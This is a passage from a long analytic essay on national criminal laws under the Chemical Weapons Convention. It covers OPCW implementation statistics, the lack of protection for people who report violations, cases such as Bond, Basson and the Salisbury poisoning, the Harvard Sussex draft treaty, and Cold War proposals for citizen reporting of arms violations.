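The Kit of 2010 covers much of the same ground in the form of a criminal code. According to a legal notice at the front, its clauses illustrate possible methods and are not model provisions. It makes separate offences of acquiring or possessing a chemical weapon (which includes developing or producing one), transferring one, using one, engaging in military preparations to use one, using riot control agents as a method of warfare, and building or owning a weapons production facility. Four more offences concern scheduled chemicals, mainly their export and import. The remaining three are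 obstructing inspectors, ignoring the licensing and declaration rules, and failing to protect confidential information.

Under the Kit, anyone who assists, conspires in or attempts one of these offences is "deemed to have committed the like offence". Article I covers assistance but does not mention attempt or conspiracy, which the Kit adds. Two chemists who agree to make mustard gas but are arrested before buying any glassware would be as guilty as if they had made it. As with intent, the Kit leaves every penalty blank, so a parliament could choose a small fine.

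The Kit treats an act that a citizen commits abroad as if it had taken place at home. It treats an act by a person of any nationality in a place under the state's control the same way, which adds the criminal law that the treaty does not expressly require for subparagraph (b). The OPCW's separate checklist, *National implementing legislation*, lists each prohibition beside the treaty provision it comes from, so that officials can check a draft line by line.

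Article VII(2) requires parties to cooperate and to afford each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", but it does not oblige a state to extradite or try a suspect. According to the Director-General's note, either another party or the OPCW itself may ask a state to prosecute, and that state has to respond. Its help could include finding the suspect, taking testimony, searching premises and handing over evidence. The note also mentions guarantees of a fair trial and protection for witnesses against incriminating themselves.

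The Kit has a clause that would let police forces exchange information about shipments of scheduled chemicals and the people who make or trade them. A foreign state would receive the information only under a reciprocity agreement and with a promise to use it for the purposes of the law. These arrangements suit cases in which both governments want to catch a smuggler, but not a case in which A ordered the weapon.

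### The record

Article VII(5) obliges each party to inform the OPCW of the measures it has taken. By November 1998, more than eighteen months after the convention entered into force, 40 of the 119 parties had done so. Officials who reviewed the submitted texts thought only 26 were comprehensive enough to carry out the convention effectively. Only 18 applied to citizens abroad, although the treaty expressly requires this.

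Progress over the next few years was slow. Sims reports that 82 parties had informed the OPCW of their implementing measures by February 2003, and that 42 had laws covering all the key areas. Of the 86 states that answered a questionnaire, eleven had no legislation to enforce any Article I obligation. He called the situation unacceptable. That spring, at the convention's first review conference, the parties agreed to draw up a plan of action on Article VII. Spence (2005), in *Achieving Effective Action on Universality and National Implementation*, thought that the biological convention could follow this example. But that treaty has no organization with lawyers to pursue governments year after year. The OPCW's staff review draft laws and pair experienced national authorities with newer ones. In the year to July 2025, they also arranged a visit for four decision makers from a country that had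 not yet passed its bill.

By 31 July 2025, 166 of the 193 parties had reported national legislation. The legislation of 130 covered all the "initial measures", the minimum that the OPCW expects of a state with no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical industry. These measures include definitions, prohibitions, penalties and jurisdiction over citizens abroad. The legislation of another 36 covered some of the measures, and the remaining 27 parties had reported none. All of these except Eritrea and Papua New Guinea had told the OPCW of a draft, but some states' drafts have been stalled for years. In March 2026 the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body between annual conferences, heard another progress report on Article VII (OPCW, 2026).

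The number of parties whose chemical weapons law fully covers their citizens' actions abroad rose from 122 in 2013 to 132 in 2025, when nine more had partial provisions. The other 52 had no reported provisions, though 25 of them had passed some kind of chemical weapons law. A chemist from one of those 25 could be prosecuted for making a chemical weapon in their own country but, as far as the OPCW knows, not for making one abroad.

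These figures show an improvement, but comparisons over the whole period are rough. The parties replaced the criteria in 2013 because they considered the old ones obsolete, so a law that officials found comprehensive in 1998 might not cover all the initial measures now. The figures also depend mostly on governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 states answered the yearly request for information, and the OPCW generally left the status of the other 57 unchanged. Only nine of the 27 states with no reported legislation replied. Some states reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping, and several national authorities admit that they lack a full overview of their country's legislation. The OPCW can check some of the reports, since 159 parties have submitted the text of at least some of their measures, and its lawyers query inconsistent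 answers.

None of this measures enforcement. A state can meet the criteria by having penalties in its law, even if police have never opened a case under it. A low number of prosecutions would be hard to interpret because it could mean that the law deters people, that nobody is investigating, or that only the government is making chemical weapons. Syria's government kept using chemical weapons after the country joined the convention in 2013. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW took up Article VII with the new authorities.

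### A colleague who wants to report

Neither Article VII nor any other part of the convention has a clause protecting people who report violations. Private individuals also have no formal way to raise a complaint. Under Article VIII, the annual conference of the parties may take up matters raised by a party or brought to it by the Executive Council. Only a party can request a challenge inspection, the convention's procedure for investigating a suspected breach at short notice. Someone who suspects a violation could write to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, but the treaty does not require anyone there to act on the letter or to keep the writer's name secret from their government.

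The general purpose criterion makes laboratory staff who report prohibited work more important. Inspectors can measure the type and quantity of a chemical, but the evidence of its purpose is in orders, budgets and conversations, which staff are better placed to know about.

The Kit does require anyone who holds information related to a chemical weapons production facility, or a suspected one, to inform the competent authority, such as the police, without delay. Failing to report would be a crime, because another clause punishes failure to provide any information the law requires. The duty works well enough against a private maker of chemical weapons. But if A's government owns the facility, the colleague has to report it to that same government, and the Kit offers him no protection for doing so.

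Two other clauses in the Kit might help him a little in court. One lets a person disclose confidential information obtained under the convention or the implementing statute if the purpose is to implement the convention, and a lawyer could argue that a report to the OPCW qualifies. The other gives the statute and the convention priority over any inconsistent law. If A had enacted both the reporting duty and the priority clause, the colleague could argue that A cannot use its secrecy law to punish him for telling the police what the statute required him to tell them. The argument is weaker for a report sent abroad, which the statute does not require, and it would not help him get his job back.

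The treaty's detailed rules on secrecy are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is as binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Information is confidential if the state it came from designates it that way, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the workings of the convention. OPCW staff may not disclose it to unauthorized people, even after they leave, and may not share what they learn through their work on a member state with any outside state, organization or person. The annex makes no exception for staff who believe that the information reveals a violation or that their superiors have ignored one.

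The Director-General must promptly investigate if there is enough indication of a breach of confidentiality or if a member state alleges one. He must impose "appropriate punitive and disciplinary measures" on staff who have broken their obligations. For a serious breach, he may also waive their immunity, which exposes them to prosecution in a national court. The annex does not set a criminal penalty. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, which drafted the organization's confidentiality policy, did not prescribe how states should apply their jurisdiction to a leak. By July 2025, 127 parties had reported full provisions protecting confidential information. The OPCW does not track provisions that protect informants, since the treaty does not require any.

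Without this secrecy, there might have been no inspections. Chemical companies would have resisted them if competitors could learn their processes, and governments would not have opened military sites to foreigners who were free to talk. The rules protect states and firms, however. Under the annex, a state can consent to the release of information that refers to it, but the person who supplied the information has no such say.

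An employee who waits for inspectors to arrive may also be unable to speak to them privately. Paragraph 46 of Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors the right to interview any facility personnel, but "in the presence of representatives of the inspected State Party". Those representatives may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the question goes in writing to the state, which answers in place of the employee. If the state refuses an interview or an answer, the team can do little more than note the refusal in its report.

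The state has other ways to learn what its employees said. Its representatives may observe all verification activities, and it can ask for copies of the information gathered about its facilities. It receives the team's preliminary findings within 24 hours after the inspection ends, and later the confidential final report. If the colleague slipped an inspector a note, nothing in the annex would keep it from his government.

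Officials have a legitimate reason to be present, since they stop inspectors from asking about matters unrelated to chemical weapons, and a nervous employee might welcome a witness. Inspectors also rely on samples and records, which do not depend on an employee's courage. But an employee who knows of a hidden program can reveal it in an interview only in front of the government that may be hiding it. The Kit's inspection clauses make his position harder, because they require personnel to provide all the relevant information that inspectors request and punish anyone who obstructs verification, while A's secrecy laws still apply to him.

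The convention gives inspectors wider access to witnesses after an alleged attack. Under Part XI of the verification annex (Acts Online, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*), they may interview and examine people who may have been affected, and interview eyewitnesses and the medical staff who treated the victims. This provision does not cover the colleague who knows of a weapon that has not been used.

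## Who has been prosecuted, and the proposal for an international crime

Laws passed under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention have led to few trials, and most defendants have been private people whom their own governments were willing to prosecute. In 2006 an American jury convicted Demetrius Crocker, a Tennessee farmhand who had tried to get sarin nerve gas from an undercover agent. In 2010 an English court jailed Ian Davison, a neo-Nazi who had made the poison ricin at home.

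### Carol Anne Bond

The United States carried out Article VII through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Section 229 of the act makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon. It follows the treaty's general purpose criterion, so any toxic chemical counts unless its holder has a peaceful or other permitted purpose. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, or death if the crime kills someone. Marquette Law School's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that few defendants face charges under section 229.

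The best known person prosecuted is Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. When she learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). The woman once suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Local prosecutors declined to bring an assault charge. Federal postal inspectors then caught Bond on camera, and federal prosecutors charged her with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but reserved the right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison.

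Bond argued that her chemicals were not chemical weapons within the meaning of the act. If they were, she said, the act was invalid, because the Constitution leaves ordinary crime to the states. She also asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision that allows Congress to carry out a valid treaty through a law it could not otherwise have passed. If she had won on that point, the federal government might have had to rely on state legislatures, which are not parties to any treaty, to enact parts of a criminalization clause.

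All nine justices voted to reverse her conviction on 2 June 2014, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, decided only the first question. Taken literally, the definition would cover household poisons and make almost any poisoning a federal crime. He held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants to extend federal power that far into the states' work, and found that the act did not do so. He also thought nobody would ordinarily call Bond's conduct chemical warfare, and doubted that the nations that ratified the convention had any interest in it. In his view, the act still covered assassination, terrorism and acts that could cause mass suffering.

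Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito thought the act plainly covered Bond but voted for her because they considered it unconstitutional in her case.

The ruling does little to protect anyone who makes nerve gas for a government or a terrorist group, but it shows that a national court can narrow a treaty's definition without consulting the other parties. The convention has no exception for local crimes, yet a later defendant can now argue that an act was a local crime and not a chemical weapons offense.

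### Wouter Basson

Wouter Basson, a cardiologist, ran Project Coast, apartheid South Africa's secret chemical and biological warfare program. The army presented it as mainly defensive. According to the International Crimes Database's *The State v. Wouter Basson*, the project's activities included developing chemicals to neutralize anti-apartheid activists and ways to slow the growth of the black population. Basson allegedly also made poisoned cigarettes, whisky and umbrellas. South Africa had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, so its government had promised not to have such a program.

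Investigators first pursued Basson over missing money. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's judgment in *S v Basson* (2005), a fraud office opened an inquiry in 1992 and questioned him for 39 days without a lawyer. Police arrested him twice in 1997, first over drugs and then over the fraud. In 1999 prosecutors charged him on 67 counts, including murder, fraud, drug offences and conspiracy. These were ordinary crimes, and proving them did not depend on either weapons convention. South Africa did not pass a statute on weapons of mass destruction until 1993, when the weapons program was nearly over.

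Before the trial began, Judge Willie Hartzenberg struck out six counts of conspiracy to commit serious crimes, mainly murder, in England, Mozambique, Swaziland and Namibia. These counts relied on a 1956 statute on riotous assemblies, and he held that it did not apply to plots made in South Africa to commit crimes abroad. Three months into the trial, the prosecution accused him of bias and asked him to step down, but he refused. In April 2002 he acquitted Basson of all the remaining charges. The Independent reported that Basson had claimed to be following state orders and working against potato blight and an epidemic of hepatitis A.

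The prosecutors appealed, and in September 2005 the Constitutional Court rejected their complaint that the judge was biased and upheld his decision to exclude the record of Basson's bail hearings. But it ruled that the conspiracy charges were valid, because the alleged plots had a real and substantial connection with South Africa, and that the state could charge him again. A few months later the prosecuting authority decided not to, since the trial court had already rejected the evidence behind those charges.

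The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which regulates doctors, opened an inquiry into Basson in 2007 and found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in December 2013. It has still not imposed a penalty. The High Court ruled that two of the three panel members should have withdrawn, and higher courts refused to hear the council's appeal. MedicalBrief, a South African medical news service, put the cost of that first attempt at 20 million rand. The council then started again, and Basson asked the High Court to stop the case permanently. Venter reports in *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson's request to halt disciplinary proceedings* that Basson argued that the events were more than 40 years old, that they involved no patients, and that he had acted as a soldier under orders. By April 2026, when Basson was 75, the court had refused his request, which left the council free to continue.

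Prosecutors failed to convict Basson, although conditions were about as good as they could expect for trying the head of a state program. The old government had fallen, the new one wanted a conviction, and he lived in the country. They failed partly because one judge did not believe their evidence and partly because they had to tie him to particular killings and frauds. If developing biological weapons had been a crime in South Africa in the 1980s, they could have charged him with running the program. He would presumably have answered that it was defensive, which the convention allows, and the trial would then have depended on the program's purpose.

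### The Salisbury suspects

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in the English city of Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Attackers had put Novichok, a nerve agent, on his front door handle. The Skripals survived, as did Nick Bailey, a police officer who had gone to the house. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with the Skripals, died that July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the same nerve agent.

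In September 2018 the Crown Prosecution Service announced it had enough evidence to charge two Russians who had travelled under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov. The charges included conspiracy to murder, attempted murder, and using and possessing Novichok contrary to the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. In 2021 it authorized similar charges against a third man, known as Sergey Fedotov. Britain says all three were officers of Russian military intelligence. Russia denies any part in the attack.

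British prosecutors have charged alleged Russian agents with a chemical weapons offence, but no trial has followed. Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, and British prosecutors did not ask it to. English courts do not normally try people who have never appeared before them. The charges restrict the men's travel, because police in a country that cooperates with Britain could arrest them on a British warrant. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires Russia to be able to punish citizens who use chemical weapons abroad, but Russia does not accept that these men did. Britain has not charged anyone with making the poison.

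Most work under the British statute is regulatory. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) covers five international inspections, licences for 11 organizations to handle the most dangerous chemicals, and the collection of information from about 350 organizations. It mentions no prosecutions.

### Scientists in state programs

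No court appears to have convicted a scientist for work in their own government's weapons program under a law that implements either convention. The clearest convictions for such work predate both treaties. In December 1949, a Soviet military court in Khabarovsk convicted twelve Japanese servicemen of preparing and using biological weapons. Several had worked in Unit 731, the Japanese army's biological warfare unit in Manchuria. The Soviet Union could try them because it had captured them. The United States spared the unit's founder, Shiro Ishii, from prosecution in return for his data.

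Suppliers have been easier to prosecute, but only after someone has used the weapon. The Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, written by a research group that wanted a new treaty on these crimes, cites the case of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who knowingly sold Iraq chemicals for its poison gas in the 1980s. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The court could not have convicted him of complicity if Iraq had only stored the gas, because the war crimes lay in its use.

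French cases over Syria also concern attacks. In November 2023 investigating judges in Paris issued arrest warrants for President Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and two generals over the sarin attacks near Damascus in August 2013. One of the generals, Ghassan Abbas, headed the chemical weapons branch of Syria's state research centre. Assad fled to Russia when his government fell in December 2024. In July 2025 France's highest court annulled his warrant because he was still president when it was issued, and the investigating judges issued a new one within days. The judges allege complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity, and neither charge required the Chemical Weapons Convention.

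### The complicit state

A government that secretly makes chemical weapons will not prosecute the chemists it hired, although a later government may, as happened in South Africa. Until then, the chemists risk prosecution only abroad.

The American act also exempts government agencies that keep a chemical weapon until it can be destroyed, and people whom the law or an appropriate official has authorized to do so. Congress needed this exemption because the workers who spent decades destroying the American stockpile had to handle chemical weapons every day. The exemption does not cover making or using the weapons. Exempting anyone with official authorization would defeat the purpose of the clause, because a government breaking the treaty could authorize the work itself. Security Council Resolution 1540 has a similar weakness, since it covers only people who act without a state's lawful authority.

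The International Criminal Court can take a case when a state is unwilling to prosecute, and it does not accept an accused person's official position as a defence. But the Harvard Sussex Program points out that the court's Rome Statute covers only the use of poison and gas, and only as a war crime. The court could not try anyone under it for making a thousand tonnes of nerve agent that was never used. The Salisbury poisoning took place in peacetime, so it was not a war crime either, though a larger campaign of poisoning might amount to a crime against humanity. A chemist who supplied the means of an attack in order to help it happen can be guilty as an accomplice.

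The court's members have since widened these provisions, extending the ban on gas to civil wars in 2010 and adding biological weapons in 2017. Both amendments cover only the use of weapons and apply only to states that accept them. The court can also generally act only if the crime happened in a member state or a member state's citizen committed it, unless the Security Council refers the situation. Syria never joined the court, and Russia and China vetoed a referral in 2014.

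### The Harvard Sussex draft

In August 1996, *International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* proposed a treaty that would make work on these weapons a crime under international law. The paper came from the Harvard Sussex Program, run by Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and Julian Perry Robinson of the University of Sussex. Legal experts helped revise the draft treaty at meetings at Harvard in 1997 and Cambridge in 1998, and the program's bulletin published it in December 1998. It was modeled on treaties against crimes such as hijacking, hostage-taking and torture, which require states to try any suspect they do not extradite.

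*A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) describes a legal gap that the proposed treaty was meant to close. A state's criminal law would generally not apply to a foreigner on its soil who had ordered or supported the production of biological weapons in another country, if that country had failed to act. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to extend their criminal law to such a person, and neither deals with extradition.

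Under the first article of the Harvard Sussex Program's *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces, acquires, stockpiles, retains, transfers or uses a biological or chemical weapon would be guilty of a crime. So would anyone who prepares or threatens to use one, or who builds a facility to make them. Helping, encouraging, attempting and ordering such acts would also be crimes. According to the commentary, general principles might already have covered ordering, but the drafters wanted above all to deter people in power.

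The draft leaves out conspiracy, because legal systems disagree about whether it should be a crime in itself. It sets no minimum quantity, because a producer could stay just below it. It also omits research. The commentary accepts the usual arms control distinction between research and development, but quotes Nicholas Sims, a scholar of the biological convention, on the "suspension of disbelief" it requires. A scientist could therefore do a good deal of early work for a weapons program without committing an offence.

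Article II rules out the defence that Basson offered. An accused person cannot plead that they acted in an official capacity, on a superior's orders or in accordance with their country's own law. They have a defence if they "reasonably believed" that the treaty allowed what they did. This would protect a technician whose managers had convinced her that she was working on vaccines. According to the commentary, however, an order alone would not make the belief reasonable. Sitting heads of state and some senior officials would keep their immunity until they left office.

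The draft would change the position of the chemist from state B who makes nerve gas in state A on A's orders and then goes on holiday to state C. If C is a party, it must have made the same acts a crime. Once C receives information that she may be in the country, it must investigate. If it is satisfied that the circumstances justify detention, it must detain her or otherwise keep her from leaving. It must then extradite her or, "without exception whatsoever", submit the case to its own prosecutors. It cannot refuse extradition on the ground that her offence was political, but it may refuse a request meant to punish her for her opinions, religion or origin.

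None of this requires A's consent. Double criminality would not be an obstacle between parties, since all would have adopted the same offences. But C's duty ends when the case reaches its prosecutors, who decide as they would in any other serious case and may drop it. They would also have trouble getting evidence from A. A chemist who never leaves A would face little risk of prosecution, like the Salisbury suspects in Russia.

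The draft does not restrict who may give C its information, so the colleague who discovered the weapon could provide it, but the draft has no provision to protect him.

### Objections and fate

*Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998) records many of the objections to the draft that lawyers, officials and scientists raised at the meeting. Some asked why making nerve gas should be an international crime when making a nuclear warhead was not. A nuclear power could try a foreigner for chemical weapons work, but the foreigner's country could not try the scientists who built the nuclear power's bombs. Others replied that the draft only extended to individuals what states had already promised, and that no comparable treaty outlawed nuclear weapons. This is a good legal answer, but it would not have satisfied governments that already resented the difference.

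Another objection was that the definitions were too vague for criminal law. Since "peaceful purposes" is open to interpretation, one state might punish work that another considered innocent. A supporter of a broad definition answered that any list of banned agents would be incomplete but would encourage people to think it was complete, which would make the treaty less effective as science advanced. Participants at the meeting discussed a defence of reasonable belief, and the published draft includes one. It would protect many people who made an honest mistake, but would not help much with borderline defensive research, where governments disagree.

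One participant worried that the treaty would discourage defectors, and suggested an amnesty for those who gave evidence. The published draft has none, which is a serious defect in a treaty aimed at secret programs. Under the draft, Britain would have had to refer a defector like Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet biological weapons scientist, to its prosecutors, who could have decided not to charge him.

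Participants also expected some states to hold friendly prosecutions, in which prosecutors do not press for a conviction or a long sentence. The rule against trying someone twice for the same offence might then protect the defendant elsewhere. One reply was that weapons offences often continue over time, so another state could charge the later conduct. Another was that the other parties could penalize a state that prosecuted half-heartedly, though a participant pointed out that governments rarely expel a state from a treaty. The published wording requires authorities to treat the case like any other grave offence, which does little to stop a state that wants to be lenient with a friendly state's scientists.

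Some participants worried more about the proposal's timing than its text. They said that governments were tired of new treaties and that many developing countries resented rules they saw as Western. One asked whether the proposal might distract from the two existing conventions.

The Netherlands presented the draft treaty to a legal working group of the Council of the European Union in January 2002. In April Britain included the idea among eleven possible measures against biological weapons, and in November its Foreign Office said it was ready to see the draft taken forward. In 2004 Meselson and Robinson suggested sending it to the legal committee of the UN General Assembly, which they thought might agree a text within a year. No such treaty has followed, and the draft leaves blank the number of ratifications it would need. The program published the draft again in 2011, and the Meselson Archive's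 *International Criminal Law* still describes it as a possible future impetus.

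## Proposals for citizens to report violations, 1956 to 1993

The Harvard Sussex draft would have punished people who make chemical and biological weapons, but it would not have protected anyone who reported them. Advocates of nuclear disarmament had taken up that problem decades earlier because they doubted that foreign inspectors could find a well-hidden bomb. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea that citizens should help monitor their own governments to a 1946 essay by the physicist Leo Szilard. Draft provisions followed about ten years later. Most were meant for a treaty abolishing nearly all weapons, which the United Nations debated at length in the early 1960s.

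### The first drafts

Lewis Bohn wrote about citizen reporting in a 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993) quotes the treaty provision that Bohn came to propose. It would oblige every participating government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to withhold information about a violation from the verification agency. Governments would have to publicize these laws, and failure to do so would be a major violation of the treaty. That last rule is useful because outsiders can check whether a government has told its people to report violations, even when they cannot find a hidden weapon.

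Bohn's provision combines a criminalization clause with a duty to report. Under it, the chemist in the earlier example would be guilty of making the weapon, and her colleague would be guilty if he did not report it. As with any criminalization clause, a government that had ordered the weapon would prosecute neither of them. The duty to report might still give the colleague a defence if he were charged with betraying secrets. It would help a member of the weapons team less, because by reporting the project she would confess to making the weapon, and the provision grants no immunity.

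Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, an early reassessment of these plans, expected a legal duty to report violations to have little effect. He thought people would mostly do nothing if their government gave them contradictory instructions, especially if changed circumstances seemed to justify the violation.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, included much fuller provisions for informants in *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958. WFM Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes the book as a carefully drafted series of amendments to the UN Charter, meant to bring about universal disarmament. The 1960 edition, which Rotblat quotes, requires any person with information about a violation to "immediately report" it to a new United Nations Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families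 asylum. No nation could "penalize directly, or indirectly" a person or organization that supplied information.

Together, these sentences give the informant permission and a duty to report, protection at home and a promise of asylum, but they leave several gaps. The United Nations has no territory, so some member state would have to admit the family. The ban on penalties binds nations, so a private employer who dismissed an informant might not breach it. The ban also protects information about "any violation", so it is unclear whether it covers someone whose honest report turns out to be wrong.

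An informant also needs a way to reach the agency that the government cannot block. Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, a study of whether inspection could work, suggested the ordinary post. The agency would keep mailing test letters to itself from all over the country, and lost or opened letters would reveal interference. Melman also wanted the agency to guarantee informants' security, by helping them move abroad if necessary. According to Portnoy, Bohn proposed telephone offices that would take anonymous calls, and a Professor Galtung wanted a radio transmitter in every household, tuned to the agency's wavelength. Portnoy preferred the post because it intruded least on governments.

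Others wanted to seek out people who knew of a violation instead of waiting for them to come forward. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places", as a supplement to physical inspection. Some writers wanted the agency to question leading scientists regularly. Bohn's *Whose Nuclear Test* (1963) applied nonphysical inspection to a nuclear test ban.

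### Szilard's million dollars

Szilard published the most detailed scheme in a satirical short story, *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961; online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019). In the story, a Russian scientist at an informal disarmament conference in Vienna in the 1980s, called on the advice of dolphins, suggests how his government could reassure the Americans. Its leader would tell the nation that any secret violation must be the work of overzealous subordinates, and that patriotic citizens should report it to an International Control Commission. The government would pay the informant $1 million.

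The details deal with most of the ways in which a government might cheat the informant:

- The commission would keep offices in every city, where a person could walk in with his whole family and make a statement.
- If the commission found a violation, the government would have to deposit the money at once. It could get the money back only by proving the information false.
- Informants could leave the country with their families. Those who stayed would report their whereabouts every six months, to show that nobody had arrested or shot them, and would collect an instalment each time.
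- Arresting or shooting an informant would itself violate the agreement, and anyone who reported that would earn another $1 million.

The six-monthly visits are the best idea in the scheme. Clark and Sohn forbade retaliation but, in the passages that Rotblat quotes, gave nobody the job of detecting it, whereas Szilard's commission would notice when an informant failed to turn up. Portnoy still found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, if the government were hostile.

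Szilard did not think a treaty should require any of this. He thought no text could foresee every evasion, so the great powers should simply keep the right to withdraw. To preserve the agreement, each would then have to find its own way to convince the others that it was not cheating, and citizen reporting was one option. This approach avoids years of bargaining over inspection, but it gives informants no treaty rights. A government that wanted to keep an agreement in force while breaking it could also run the offices and pay rewards for trivial discoveries.

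In the story, an informant might also give away the location of the legal missiles that states still keep and protect by moving them around, so the characters agree that governments may "inspect" informants as they pass on information. That would destroy much of the informants' protection, since officials would know who had spoken and what he had said. Some of the fictional Americans also doubt that their country would withdraw even if an informant revealed a serious violation. The Russians reply that they can deal with American distrust of Russia, but not with Americans' distrust of their own government.

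Szilard (1961) made the same proposal in earnest in *On Disarmament*, a paper for a Pugwash meeting of scientists in Vermont. An American president would appeal to Americans and pay the award tax-free. But Szilard acknowledged that people would tire of looking if nobody had hidden any bombs, and that Soviet citizens would not believe that a subordinate agency had acted against orders.

He proposed a game in which the government would appoint committees of three to seven people, each to hide a real bomb or rocket. Members could lie, cheat and threaten to keep it hidden, and would earn a second salary for every year that nobody found it. The government would deposit a sealed description of each hiding place with the commission, mixed in with envelopes that held blank paper. Citizens who found a weapon would get a reward. By opening a random sample of envelopes from time to time, other nations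 could estimate how many weapons were still hidden, and so how long a weapon usually stayed hidden. If that was a year or two, they could assume that an illegal weapon would stay hidden no longer.

The game would also make reporting easier on the conscience, since a citizen who found a bomb would not have to decide whether his government was breaking its word. A government seriously trying to hide an illegal bomb could use the army, the secret police and the threat of prison, so Szilard's inference that it could hide one no better than its committees hid theirs is doubtful.

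In September 1960, as Portnoy recounts, a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors and report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Szilard discussed it with Khrushchev that October and had further talks in Moscow in December. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider the idea, but unsure whether the government could create conditions in which people would dare to report violations.

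### The poll of 1958

Melman's study included an opinion poll designed by William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University. George Gallup's polling organization and its partners interviewed people in five countries in March 1958, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* did so in Japan. They first asked whether people favoured a worldwide organization that would make sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear weapons and missiles. They then asked whether each person should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them, and finally whether the respondent would report someone in his or her own country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

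| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall as the questions became more personal, and it did in most countries, but in the United States it rose. Many Americans explained that citizens ought to report violations if the law required it. This is some evidence for writing the duty into a statute, at least in a country where people respect the law.

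Among scientists and engineers, 84 per cent were willing to report, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat considered them the key group because they would be the most likely to recognize a forbidden project. But only 51 of them were questioned across the six countries. The comparison also pools the countries, and if most of the 51 were American, for example, they were hardly more willing than other Americans.

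Rotblat overstated the strength of the poll. He wrote that the samples matched the populations by age and sex, and that men and women gave the same answers. According to Evan, women were badly underrepresented in the Indian sample, and 43 per cent of the Japanese sample had a college degree. In India, 44 per cent of women would report violations, compared with 69 per cent of men. The differences between the sexes were negligible only in Britain and the United States.

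Portnoy found a more basic flaw in the question about "someone" making weapons, which does not say that this could be the respondent's own government or a person working for it. Reporting a criminal gang is very different from reporting one's own government. Evan himself doubted how well answers to a new and hypothetical question could predict behaviour. Melman replied that even half the stated numbers would be a great help. This is partly right, since an agency needs only a few informants, but they have to be people who know about the prohibited work. Portnoy also mentions a 1964 Norwegian survey with similar results. Neither poll covered a communist country.

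### Rotblat's argument

Interest in citizen reporting faded as the Cold War intensified. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project and helped found the Pugwash movement, revived it after the Soviet Union collapsed. He called the wider idea societal verification, meaning any method of checking treaty compliance that relies on the community instead of technical experts.

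He wrote that verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective is good enough for most weapons. A treaty abolishing nuclear weapons needs something very close to 100 per cent, because a state that secretly kept even a few could blackmail the rest. Instruments and inspectors would improve but were unlikely to become that effective, so another method was needed as well.

He argued that citizens could close this gap, because a secret arsenal needs complex facilities and many people with special skills. Some of them would fear nuclear war enough to speak, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The government would therefore risk exposure long before it gained anything from cheating. The treaty had to make reporting both a right and a duty, and require every party to write that into its own law, so that informing an international body would no longer be treason.

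This closes the gap only as far as citizens report violations that inspectors miss. If inspectors miss 5 per cent of violations and citizens report half of those, 2.5 per cent still go undetected. Cutting that to half a per cent would require citizens to report nine in ten of the violations inspectors missed, which would tend to be the best-hidden projects with the most carefully chosen staff.

The number of people involved matters even more. If each person who knows of a project independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, exposure is practically certain when 1,000 people know, but the chance is only about 18 per cent when 20 know. Portnoy had already pointed out that neither superpower could secretly build enough missiles to upset a balance of more than a thousand on each side without thousands of its citizens knowing. Under a total ban, however, he thought a small group of scientists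 and politicians might put together three or four warheads that fit into suitcases. Rotblat demands near certainty because a few weapons would matter under such a ban, but a cheat who needs only a few weapons also needs fewer accomplices.

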